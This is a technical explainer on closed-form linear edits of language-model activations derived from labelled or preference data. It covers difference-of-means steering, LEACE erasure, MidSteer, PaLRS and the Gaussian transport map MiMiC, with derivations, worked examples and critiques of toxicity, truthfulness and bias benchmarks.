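# Closed-form linear edits of language model activations derived from preference data

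## Activations, preference pairs and the statistics taken from them

Closed-form activation editing techniques change what a language model writes without training it further. To predict the next piece of a text, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. On average, these numbers differ between text that people want from a model, such as truthful or civil answers, and text that they reject. Researchers measure the difference on a few dozen to a few thousand labelled examples, derive one linear correction from it, and apply that correction to the model. They have done this mostly to reduce toxic language, social bias and false answers. The method is appealing because the calculation takes only minutes. It is less clear whether such a simple correction can change one trait without affecting the model's other abilities. That depends a good deal on what goes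 into the calculation and on how researchers score the result.

### Activations and where to edit them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they work. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each vector and keeps its length the same. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

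An activation is the vector that a layer computes at one token position. Braun studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations at the layer outputs alone, each with 4,096 numbers.

An edit can act on any part of a layer. Attention heads carry information from other positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Normalisation layers rescale the vectors to keep them within a steady range.

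Researchers disagree about the best site to edit, and for now they choose it by trial and error. Braun edits the residual stream after layer 13. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) edits only the last hidden layer, while *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) edits the MLP outputs of the last several layers. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) tried several sites in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Normalisation layers generally worked best for their method, though attention outputs worked better for toxicity on Llama3-8B. Their explanation, which they call naive, is that rescaled activations stay in a reasonable range, which makes the map more reliable.

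"Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. An edit at inference time replaces the activation h at the chosen site with Wh + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector, and all downstream computation uses the altered vector. The model's weights don't change, so switching the edit off restores the original model. However, Rodríguez and colleagues point out that an edit of fixed strength that follows a linear layer can be merged into that layer's weights, where it adds no computation per token.

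### From pairs of texts to a few matrices

A preference pair is two texts, usually two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as preferred. One of Braun's pairs offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The two texts are identical up to the last token, which is the letter of the chosen answer. Braun runs both through the model and stores the activation at that letter. The target behaviour in this data set is short-sightedness, so "10 dollars right now" is the preferred answer; someone who wanted a patient model would swap the labels. Plus marks the preferred side, toward which the edit moves activations, and minus marks the dispreferred side, so pair i gives two vectors, h₊(i) and h₋(i).

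Most answers run to many tokens, each with its own activation, and the method has to reduce these to a single vector, a step called pooling. The common choice is to use the last token because, as Singh and colleagues note, only the last position has the entire text as context. The alternative is to average over all tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model that, before editing, wrote toxic text 4.17% of the time and scored 53.06 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Last-token pooling cut toxicity to 0.47% but lowered the MMLU score to 48.49, while averaging cut toxicity to 0.70% and lowered the score to 51.87. The choice of pooling had a large effect here, though this was only one method on one model. With last-token pooling, most methods also fit the map at one position and then apply it at every position, a mismatch that matters particularly for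 the covariance methods.

The simplest summary of the pooled vectors is the pair of means, μ₋ and μ₊. Their difference, μ₊ − μ₋, is the most common steering vector, and contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method Braun examines, adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. MiMiC, the more elaborate of the two methods that Singh and colleagues derive, also uses the covariance matrices Σ₋ and Σ₊. These measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together, so the edit can match the spread of the preferred activations as well as their centre. With 4,096 coordinates, however, a covariance matrix has nearly 17 million entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues first compressed Llama 2's vectors to 768 coordinates. Linear-AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating every coordinate separately.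 It sorts the coordinate's values on each side and fits a straight line from one sorted list to the other.

Qiu and colleagues also record neutral activations h(i), which come from giving the model the prompt without either labelled answer. They compute two cross-covariances. Ω₊ is the average of h(i)h₊(i)ᵀ over all examples, and Ω₋ is the same average with h₋(i) in place of h₊(i). If the activations have mean zero, the entry in row j and column k of Ω₊ measures how much coordinate j of the neutral activation and coordinate k of the preferred one vary together.

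Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, work with the differences themselves. Their method, ProFS, stacks the vectors h₋(i) − h₊(i) as the rows of a matrix and looks for the few directions that account for most of it. (Their paper puts the plus sign on the toxic side; the signs here are converted.)

| Statistic | Does it need pairs? | Method | Where the edit acts |
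|---|---|---|---|
| Two means | No | CAA; mean matching, by Singh and colleagues | Residual stream; last hidden layer |
| Two means and two covariances | No | MiMiC, by Singh and colleagues | Last hidden layer |
| Sorted values of each coordinate | No | Linear-AcT, by Rodríguez and colleagues | Mostly normalisation or attention outputs |
| Two cross-covariances with neutral activations | Yes | Spectral editing, by Qiu and colleagues | MLP outputs of the last several layers |
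| Matrix of paired differences | Yes | ProFS, by Uppaal and colleagues | MLP weights from a middle layer upward |

Braun notes that the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means, so a steering vector comes out the same however the texts are paired. Covariances don't depend on the pairing either, because each is computed from one set of texts alone. Singh and colleagues could therefore fit their toxicity maps on separate sets of toxic and harmless comments.

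The statistics in the last two rows of the table depend on which answers are paired. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording, and subtraction removes what they share. If the pairs were shuffled, subtraction would leave in differences of topic, and the cross-covariances of centred activations would tend to zero.

Some paired data sets are not well matched. In the data that Uppaal and colleagues use, one harmless text says that something "begins as a short film", while its toxic partner says that it begins as a dumpster fire. The two texts differ after the opening words, so subtracting their activations cancels only part of the content.

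### What the labels record

Very little of this data records anyone's preference between two answers. Singh and colleagues build their toxicity maps from comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. Their fairness experiments move biographies of men toward biographies of women, a direction they chose for convenience. Qiu and colleagues use factual and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, and right and wrong answers from a bias test. Uppaal and colleagues use Wikipedia passages as the "preferred" texts, and take the dispreferred ones from a language model that another technique, PPLM, had pushed toward toxicity. Their further experiments use two datasets closer to ordinary preference data. PKU-Safe RLHF sorts its examples by individual preference, and HH-Golden is a variant of a well-known set of human comparisons, with the preferred answers rewritten by GPT-4.

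Most of the evidence concerns properties with a fairly sharp label, such as "toxic" or "hallucinated". A person who prefers one answer to another may be weighing accuracy, tone and length at once, so a map that works for sharp labels may not work for preferences.

### Closed form and its alternatives

An edit is closed-form when its parameters come directly from a formula or a standard matrix decomposition. The usual decomposition is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength. Computing the edit requires no learning rate or stopping rule, and the same data always give the same edit. Researchers still tune settings such as the layer, the number of directions to keep and the steering strength (how much of the edit to apply).

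Preference training instead adjusts the language model's weights by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce an error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to dispreferred ones, measured against a frozen copy of itself.

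Gradient descent can also produce a steering vector. Braun describes early work by Subramani and colleagues, who optimised randomly initialised vectors until adding one made GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. Adding such a vector is a linear edit, like adding a difference of means, but it is not closed-form.

Qiu and colleagues computed their edit in 140 seconds from 1,000 examples and in 152 seconds from 2,000. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with LoRA, a form of gradient training that uses relatively little compute, took 299 and 1,190 seconds respectively.

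### The yardsticks and their blind spots

The usual test for toxicity is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a set of sentence openings. They come from 100,000 sentences of web text, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The model continues each opening and a classifier scores the continuation. The original classifier is Perspective API, a commercial service built on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score is read as a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. Two common summaries are expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the toxic fraction, which is the share of continuations above the threshold.

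Each group runs the toxicity test differently, so their figures are not comparable. Singh and colleagues use 10,000 non-toxic prompts and score the outputs with Perspective. Rodríguez and colleagues use 1,000 random prompts and another classifier, and Uppaal and colleagues use the hardest prompts and a third classifier. Even for the same outputs, the result depends on the scorer. For unedited Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues report 4.17% toxic text by their classifier and 13.42% when a second language model acts as judge.

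Classifiers also differ in what they measure. Perspective defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. One of the sharpest disagreements in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) is over a politely worded passage advertising marijuana seeds, which scores 0.93 on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 0.08 on Perspective. Toxicity scores also don't measure whether the text makes sense. When Uppaal and colleagues left one step out of ProFS, toxicity on GPT-2 was 9.91%, compared with 26.83% for the full method, because the model was producing gibberish.

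*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody can score a new method on the scale that Singh and colleagues used.

Papers usually measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of correct and incorrect answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the single best answer. MC2 is the share of the probability given to all the listed answers that falls on correct ones. Neither metric scores answers the model writes itself, and scores for those can move in the opposite direction. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples lowered MC1 from 36.96 to 35.74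 but raised the score for free answers that were both truthful and informative from 33.29 to 42.59.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Qiu and colleagues use the version in which the context determines the answer, so "unknown" is always wrong. Accuracy on this version depends on reading comprehension and how often the model chooses an answer other than "unknown", as well as on bias. One non-linear variant of their edit raised accuracy from 43.02% to 46.57% as "unknown" answers became rarer, but the separate bias score worsened from 5.8% to 8.1%. This version also omits the ambiguous questions, where stereotypes have the most scope to influence the answer.

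The Bios data set consists of short biographies from the web with labels for gender and for one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict the profession from the activations. For each profession y they compute

gap(y) = P(classifier answers y | a man whose profession is y) − P(classifier answers y | a woman whose profession is y)

and then take the root mean square over all 28. This is the true-positive-rate gap. For unedited Llama 2-7B it is 0.143, or roughly 14 percentage points in a typical profession. The squaring hides which gender loses out. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap at all, so the number means little without the accuracy beside it. It also says nothing about generated text, since the model writes none in this test.

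Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Papers use it in two tests. The first measures the edited model's perplexity on fixed text, such as Wikipedia sentences. This shows whether the model still predicts ordinary prose, but not what it writes. The second measures another model's perplexity on the edited model's output. This catches gibberish but gives good scores to dull and repetitive text, so Singh and colleagues also count distinct word sequences.

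Perplexity on Wikipedia and perplexity of generated text can rank methods in opposite orders, so a paper that reports only one gives an incomplete comparison. On Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that ActAdd, which adds the difference from a single pair, raised Wikipedia perplexity from 13.98 to 14.69 but left the perplexity of generated text almost unchanged (6.67 against 6.68). Their own version of the difference of means raised Wikipedia perplexity only to 14.21 but raised the perplexity of generated text to 7.59.

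MMLU tests whether a model keeps its general ability after an edit. Its questions, on school, university and professional subjects, are multiple-choice, so a model can do well by recognising the right option. Qiu and colleagues report that a non-linear edit meant to reduce bias lowered Llama 2-7B-Chat's MMLU score only from 46.45 to 45.30. The same edit lowered its score on Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself, from 22.83 to 14.90.

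## Matching the means: adding one vector, or erasing one direction

The simplest closed-form edit takes the difference between the mean activations of the two sides of the preference data and adds it to an activation. Researchers were already using this edit without a justification when Singh and colleagues proved that no other affine edit that makes the two means equal changes the activations less, by one precise measure. Erasure, a related edit, removes the direction in which the means differ, so that a linear classifier can't tell the two sides apart. Both edits move activations along the same line, but they suit different problems.

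### Why translation is the smallest change

Suppose an edit replaces each dispreferred activation h with Wh + b and leaves the preferred ones alone. Singh and colleagues require the edited activations to have the same mean as the preferred ones, and look for the W and b that change the activations least in mean squared distance. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same answer:

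1. Matching the means requires Wμ₋ + b = μ₊, so b = μ₊ − Wμ₋. Only W is still free.
2. With this b, the edit moves h by (W − I)(h − μ₋) + (μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.
3. The first term averages to zero over the dispreferred activations, so the cross term vanishes from the mean squared change. What remains is E‖(W − I)(h − μ₋)‖² + ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖².
4. The second part doesn't depend on W. The first can't be negative, and W = I makes it zero.

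The best edit is therefore h + (μ₊ − μ₋), a translation. Any stretching or rotation adds to the distance without bringing the means closer.

This solution is unique only if the dispreferred activations vary in every direction. A hundred examples can't vary in all 4,096 directions of a Llama 2-7B activation, so many choices of W would give the same results on the fitting examples but different results on new text. The identity is the cautious choice because it changes nothing in directions the examples give no information about.

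In contrastive activation addition (CAA), a steering strength α of 1 gives exactly the vector in the proof, and a larger α overshoots the preferred mean. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making answers more truthful, instead edits the few attention heads whose outputs best let a linear classifier separate true statements from false ones. In its mean-shift form, it adds ασθ to each chosen head's output, where θ is the difference of means scaled to length one and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, so α is the size of the shift in standard deviations.

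The proof concerns an edit to dispreferred activations only, but CAA and ITI add their vectors whether or not the model was about to write something bad. Adding the same vector to both preferred and dispreferred activations leaves the gap between their means unchanged, and it pushes the activations of already acceptable text beyond the preferred mean. The proof also measures change as distance between activations, but a short move in a direction that strongly affects the output can alter it more than a long move in another direction.

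### Why the difference of means is hard to beat

A separate argument starts from the fact that people sometimes mislabel statements as true or false, and that the model may represent something that only correlates with truth. EleutherAI, the research group behind the erasure method described below, asked in a blog post which direction is safest to add in that case. In the post's setup, the model computes its own version of the concept from an activation x as a linear score βᵀx + c, with β and c unknown. The post assumes only that this score predicts the human labels better than a constant guess.

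β therefore has a positive dot product with the difference of means. Otherwise, the score would be no higher on average for the preferred examples than for the others, and it couldn't achieve a lower loss than a constant score under the usual loss functions. Adding the difference of means therefore always raises the model's score. Any other direction has a component at right angles to the difference of means, and some permitted β has a large enough negative dot product with that component that the edit could lower the score. The difference of means is "worst-case optimal" in this sense. The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, and it applies to a linear readout, whereas the layers after an edit are not linear.

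*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares ways of finding the vector in an idealised case, where each preferred activation equals its dispreferred partner plus the same vector v. Averaging the paired differences recovers v exactly. A classifier trained to separate preferred from dispreferred activations may only approximate v's direction, and other methods often miss it too. Real pairs don't all differ by the same vector, so the example supports averaging as a sensible default but doesn't show how well it performs on real data.

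Directions can also come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperformed them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark. The original weakness may have had less to do with the features than with how researchers chose among them. The difference of means uses labels from the start, which could explain a good part of its strength.

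### When no linear classifier can recover the concept

A linear classifier scores an activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations "linearly guard" a label if, for every convex loss function, no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They proved that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

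One half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase the expected loss of a linear score (Jensen's inequality). When the means are equal, this replacement gives every activation the same score, so no linear score can do better than a constant.

For the other half, if the means differ, adding a small enough weight along μ₊ − μ₋ to the best constant guess lowers the expected cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The constant guess was therefore not the best available. The means are equal exactly when the label has zero covariance with every coordinate, and the erasure formula uses this second form of the condition.

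"Useless" has a narrow meaning here, because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples usefully when the class means are equal. Suppose every preferred activation scores 0, while three-quarters of the dispreferred ones score −1 and the rest score 3. Both means are 0, but the preferred activation scores higher in three-quarters of random pairs. Non-linear classifiers may recover even more information, and a language model is itself non-linear.

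### Erasing a direction with LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the affine map that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change, when the same map must apply to both sides. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of all the activations together, z the label, and Σ_xz the covariance between activations and label. The formula of Belrose and colleagues, with their whitening matrix renamed A, is

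r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ), where A = (Σ^{1/2})⁺

The superscript plus denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of AΣ_xz. The calculation first subtracts the mean and whitens the result, rescaling it so that the variance is equal in all directions. It then picks out the part that correlates with the label, reverses the whitening and subtracts that part from x. Singh and colleagues restate the formula using Σ^{1/2} for the whitening matrix, so code that treats the symbol as an ordinary square root would apply the two rescalings in the wrong order.

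With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies. Writing δ for μ₊ − μ₋,

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Each activation moves along the difference of means, just as in translation, but the distance depends on where it starts.

A small example with two coordinates illustrates the comparison. Four dispreferred points have mean (−1, 0) and four preferred points have mean (1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The pooled variances are 3 and 1, and the covariance between the coordinates is 1. With these values, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the second.

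| Dispreferred point | After translation | After LEACE | Preferred point | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

Translation moves the dispreferred points exactly onto the preferred ones, but only because the two groups have the same shape. LEACE sends both groups to the same two points, with a mean squared change of 2. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the means, but with a mean squared change of 3. LEACE changes the points less because the coordinates are correlated, so it can keep the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts.

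Setting that coordinate to zero is an orthogonal projection. Many steering methods erase a concept this way, subtracting an activation's component along the difference of means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this projection is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Raw activations don't meet those conditions, so the projection usually changes them more than necessary.

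If each activation's label is known at the time of the edit, erasure can change the activations even less. A follow-up post by EleutherAI derives the best eraser for that case, x − Σ_xzΣ_zz⁺(z − E[z]), where Σ_zz is the variance of the label. In the example, it moves every dispreferred point one unit to the right and every preferred point one unit to the left, for a mean squared change of 1. Translation moves the dispreferred points two units and leaves the preferred points in place. With known labels, steering and erasing therefore use the same direction and differ only in how they move each group along it.

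### Why erasing toxicity doesn't make a model polite

LEACE brings both sides to the overall mean of the fitting data, so it moves preferred activations back as well as dispreferred ones forward. In the example, it moved the preferred point (3, 1) back to (1, 1). If the fitting data held nine toxic comments for every harmless one, erasure would move the harmless activations nine-tenths of the way to the toxic mean. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that has lost the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text could even write toxic text more often.

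Erasure makes more sense for social bias, where the aim is often to stop the model from using an attribute. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, and then predicted professions in the Bios data set. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the true-positive-rate gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average activations of men and women overall, not within each profession, so a new classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

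Erasing a concept can also make the model's predictions much worse if the model relies on that concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. They fitted the edits in layer order, because an edit to one layer changes the activations in all later ones. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69, so the harm came from losing the part-of-speech information. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than guessing tokens by their overall frequency (2.90).

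A concept may also overlap with something worth keeping. Many professions are associated with one gender, so erasing gender also removes some information about profession. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constraint to the LEACE problem. The matrix P must still satisfy PΣ_xz = 0, which erases the concept z, but it must also satisfy PΣ_xy = Σ_xy, which preserves the covariance with a task label y. The least-change solution again has a closed form. Holstege and colleagues called the method SPLICE in June 2025 and renamed it SPLINCE in the later NeurIPS version.

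Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", measuring how strongly Llama 2 7B favoured "he" over "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for stereotype (plumbers are stereotypically male) and another for factual gender (a waitress is a woman). Before editing, each extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79. The factor for factual gender, originally 15.71, fell to 12.14 under LEACE but rose to 24.27 under SPLICE. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 under LEACE and to 13.43 under SPLICE. SPLICE retained more factual information than LEACE, but preserving a covariance doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. They made all these edits in the last layer, and they report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

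Gaintseva and colleagues try to turn erasure into steering. Subtracting twice what LEACE removes reflects the activations, which turns helpful text toxic as readily as it turns toxic text helpful. Their method, MidSteer, makes the change one-way. It finds the affine map that changes the activations least while making their covariance with the source label (toxic) match their original covariance with the target label (helpful).

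On toxic prompts, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.371 to 0.281 and left its helpfulness score unchanged. The LEACE reflection lowered toxicity only to about 0.345. A strong version of the ordinary projection, called "vanilla steering", did not reduce toxicity (0.380), and it lowered the score for responses about unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. Vanilla steering subtracts a multiple of a projection, so its failure is not evidence against adding the difference of means. MidSteer's best result came at strength 5, while the proof that it makes the least change applies at strength 1.

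### From preference pairs to a steering vector: PaLRS

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) applies the difference of means to the kind of data normally used for DPO. Its method, PaLRS, samples 100 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from each of two public preference data sets, one for mathematics and one for code. La Cava and Tagarelli chose these subjects because answers are clearly right or wrong, so the preferences are mostly about correctness rather than taste.

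PaLRS has the model read each answer without its question. It records the residual stream at the formatting tokens that follow the answer, in layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Each combination of token position and layer gives one difference of means. PaLRS selects the difference that has the largest dot product with the mean activation of the chosen answers, and rescales it to the length of that mean. It then adds α times the rescaled vector at every token position in the selected layer. Rescaling keeps the direction of the difference but discards its original length, so Singh and colleagues' least-change result no longer applies.

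La Cava and Tagarelli tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen reference model. They used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 preference pairs for this training and kept the best result.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | HumanEval, before → after | Gain over DPO and SimPO, GSM8K | Gain over SimPO, HumanEval |
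|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.48 | tie with SimPO | 11.6% |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 13% | 9.8% |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 10% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 29% | 27.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 2% | 9.1% |

The gains in the last two columns are relative. SimPO did at least as well as DPO on HumanEval. Side effects were mostly small. On five other benchmarks, the average change was around 1% or less for four of the models, but Llama 3B lost 3.19% with the mathematics vector. The code vector also lowered Llama 1B's mathematics score by 9.9%. Computing the steered Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

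These results are impressive for a hundred pairs, but the comparison favours PaLRS. For each model and task, La Cava and Tagarelli ran a grid search over the token position, layer, strength and the random seed that picks the 100 pairs. For mathematics on Llama 8B, the best combination was seed 245, the fourth token from the end, layer 28 of 32 and a strength of 0.6. DPO and SimPO used preset training settings for each data size, with no comparable search.

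A grid search is a form of tuning, even when a formula produces each vector. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest using held-out preference data to tune the strength, but they describe no held-out set for their own search, and the table gives results for the best settings. If they chose those settings by benchmark score, some of the improvement is luck that would not carry over to new problems. The search also adds computing time, because every combination of settings requires building and scoring a steered model. It is still needed, because all five models showed signs of oversteering at a strength of 1.0, and Mistral and Llama 1B began to show them at 0.4 to 0.6.

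## Matching means and covariances: the Gaussian transport map

Adding the difference of means shifts the distribution of dispreferred activations without changing its shape. If the preferred activations have a different spread, some of the edited ones end up where preferred activations are rare. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, MiMiC (short for "minimally modified counterfactuals"), which gives the edited activations both the mean and the covariance matrix of the preferred ones. In their experiments, MiMiC worked better than the mean shift on gender bias and toxicity but not on dialect bias. However, a covariance matrix takes far more data to estimate than a mean, and MiMiC does more harm than the mean shift when applied to activations that should not be edited.

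### Deriving the map

MiMiC replaces each dispreferred activation h with

μ₊ + A(h − μ₋), where A = Σ₋^{-1/2} (Σ₋^{1/2} Σ₊ Σ₋^{1/2})^{1/2} Σ₋^{-1/2}

Here Σ^{1/2} is the matrix counterpart of a positive square root: a symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Σ^{-1/2} is its inverse, which exists only if the activations vary in every direction. The derivation shows where each factor comes from:

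1. Matching the means leaves an edit of the form μ₊ + W(h − μ₋), with only W free. The edited activations have covariance WΣ₋Wᵀ, which must equal Σ₊.
2. The mean squared change is then ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² + tr Σ₋ + tr Σ₊ − 2 tr(WΣ₋), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes tr(WΣ₋) as large as possible.
3. Let K = Σ₋^{1/2}WΣ₋^{1/2}. Its trace equals tr(WΣ₋), and the covariance condition becomes KKᵀ = M, where M = Σ₋^{1/2}Σ₊Σ₋^{1/2}.
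4. Every K that meets this condition is M^{1/2} times a rotation or reflection. The trace is largest with no rotation or reflection at all, so K = M^{1/2}. Solving for W gives A.

In use, the right-hand factor Σ₋^{-1/2} acts first and whitens the centred activations. The other two factors then give the resulting round cloud the shape of the preferred one. A short calculation confirms that the covariances match:

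AΣ₋A = Σ₋^{-1/2} M^{1/2} (Σ₋^{-1/2} Σ₋ Σ₋^{-1/2}) M^{1/2} Σ₋^{-1/2} = Σ₋^{-1/2} M Σ₋^{-1/2} = Σ₊

The bracket in the middle is the identity matrix, so the two square roots of M meet and give M.

More than one matrix turns Σ₋ into Σ₊, so the two matching conditions do not determine the map on their own. *Subspace Detours* (2019), for example, gives a matrix built from Cholesky factors, which are triangular square roots of the covariances. An appendix by Singh and colleagues mistakenly states that the conditions do determine the map, and that minimising the change is therefore irrelevant. A is the only positive definite solution, as Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. It stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without rotating it.

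If both covariances equal Σ, then M is Σ², its square root is Σ, and A is the identity. The map then reduces to the translation h + (μ₊ − μ₋).

### Why it is an optimal transport map

An optimal transport map turns one distribution into another with the least movement, measured here by mean squared distance. A Gaussian (normal) distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, and an affine map turns one Gaussian into another. So if both distributions are Gaussian, MiMiC reproduces the entire preferred distribution.

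The map also does this with the least movement. By Brenier's theorem, a map is optimal if it is the gradient of a convex function. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), an affine map is such a gradient exactly when its matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and A is both. Singh and colleagues credit the Gaussian result to Knott and Smith (1984).

Real activations are not Gaussian. MiMiC still matches their mean and covariance, but it can't remove other differences, such as separate clusters (which Abdullaev and colleagues model with mixtures of Gaussians). It also still makes the smallest mean squared change of any map, linear or not, that matches the means and covariances. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) cites a theorem that moving between any two distributions requires at least as large a mean squared change as moving between Gaussians with the same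 means and covariances, and MiMiC's change equals that lower bound.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The dispreferred group has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This group has standard deviations of 2 and 1, so it is wider than it is tall. The preferred group has mean (3, 1) and covariance diag(1, 4), so it is taller than it is wide.

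Then M = diag(2, 1) · diag(1, 4) · diag(2, 1) = diag(4, 4), and its square root is diag(2, 2). Multiplying by Σ₋^{-1/2} = diag(1/2, 1) on both sides gives A = diag(1/2, 2). The map halves the first coordinate, doubles the second, and then adds the preferred mean.

| Edit | Where (2, 1) goes | Covariance of the edited group | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (5, 2) | diag(4, 1) | 10 |
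| MiMiC | (4, 3) | diag(1, 4) | 12 |
| Quarter turn, then translation | (2, 3) | diag(1, 4) | 20 |

The point (2, 1) starts one standard deviation above its group's mean in both coordinates. MiMiC moves it to one standard deviation above the preferred mean in both. Translation moves it to two standard deviations above the preferred mean in the first coordinate and half of one in the second. The quarter turn and MiMiC match the covariances equally well, but the quarter turn moves the activations much further on average.

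### Bias by neighbours

Even when no linear classifier can recover gender from a set of vectors, those of women may still lie mostly near those of other women. Gonen and Goldberg described this problem in 2019 and called it bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues turn it into a number:

bias = | E‖h₋ − h₋′‖² − E‖h₋ − h₊‖² |

Here h₋ and h₋′ are the activations of two independently chosen dispreferred examples, and h₊ is the activation of a preferred example. The bias is zero when h₋ is, on average, as far from h₋′ as from h₊.

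For two independent vectors, the mean squared distance is the sum of the traces of their covariances plus the squared distance between their means. Before editing, the bias is the gap between 2 tr Σ₋ and tr Σ₋ + tr Σ₊ + ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖². After MiMiC, both groups have mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, so both quantities equal 2 tr Σ₊ and the bias is zero. This result holds for any distribution with a finite mean and covariance.

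The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation uses only the means and the traces of the covariances. In the worked example, both covariances have trace 5, and translation alone reduces the bias from 10 to zero. But the translated group still forms a wide ellipse that crosses the other group's tall one, and points at the ends of either ellipse have neighbours mostly from their own group.

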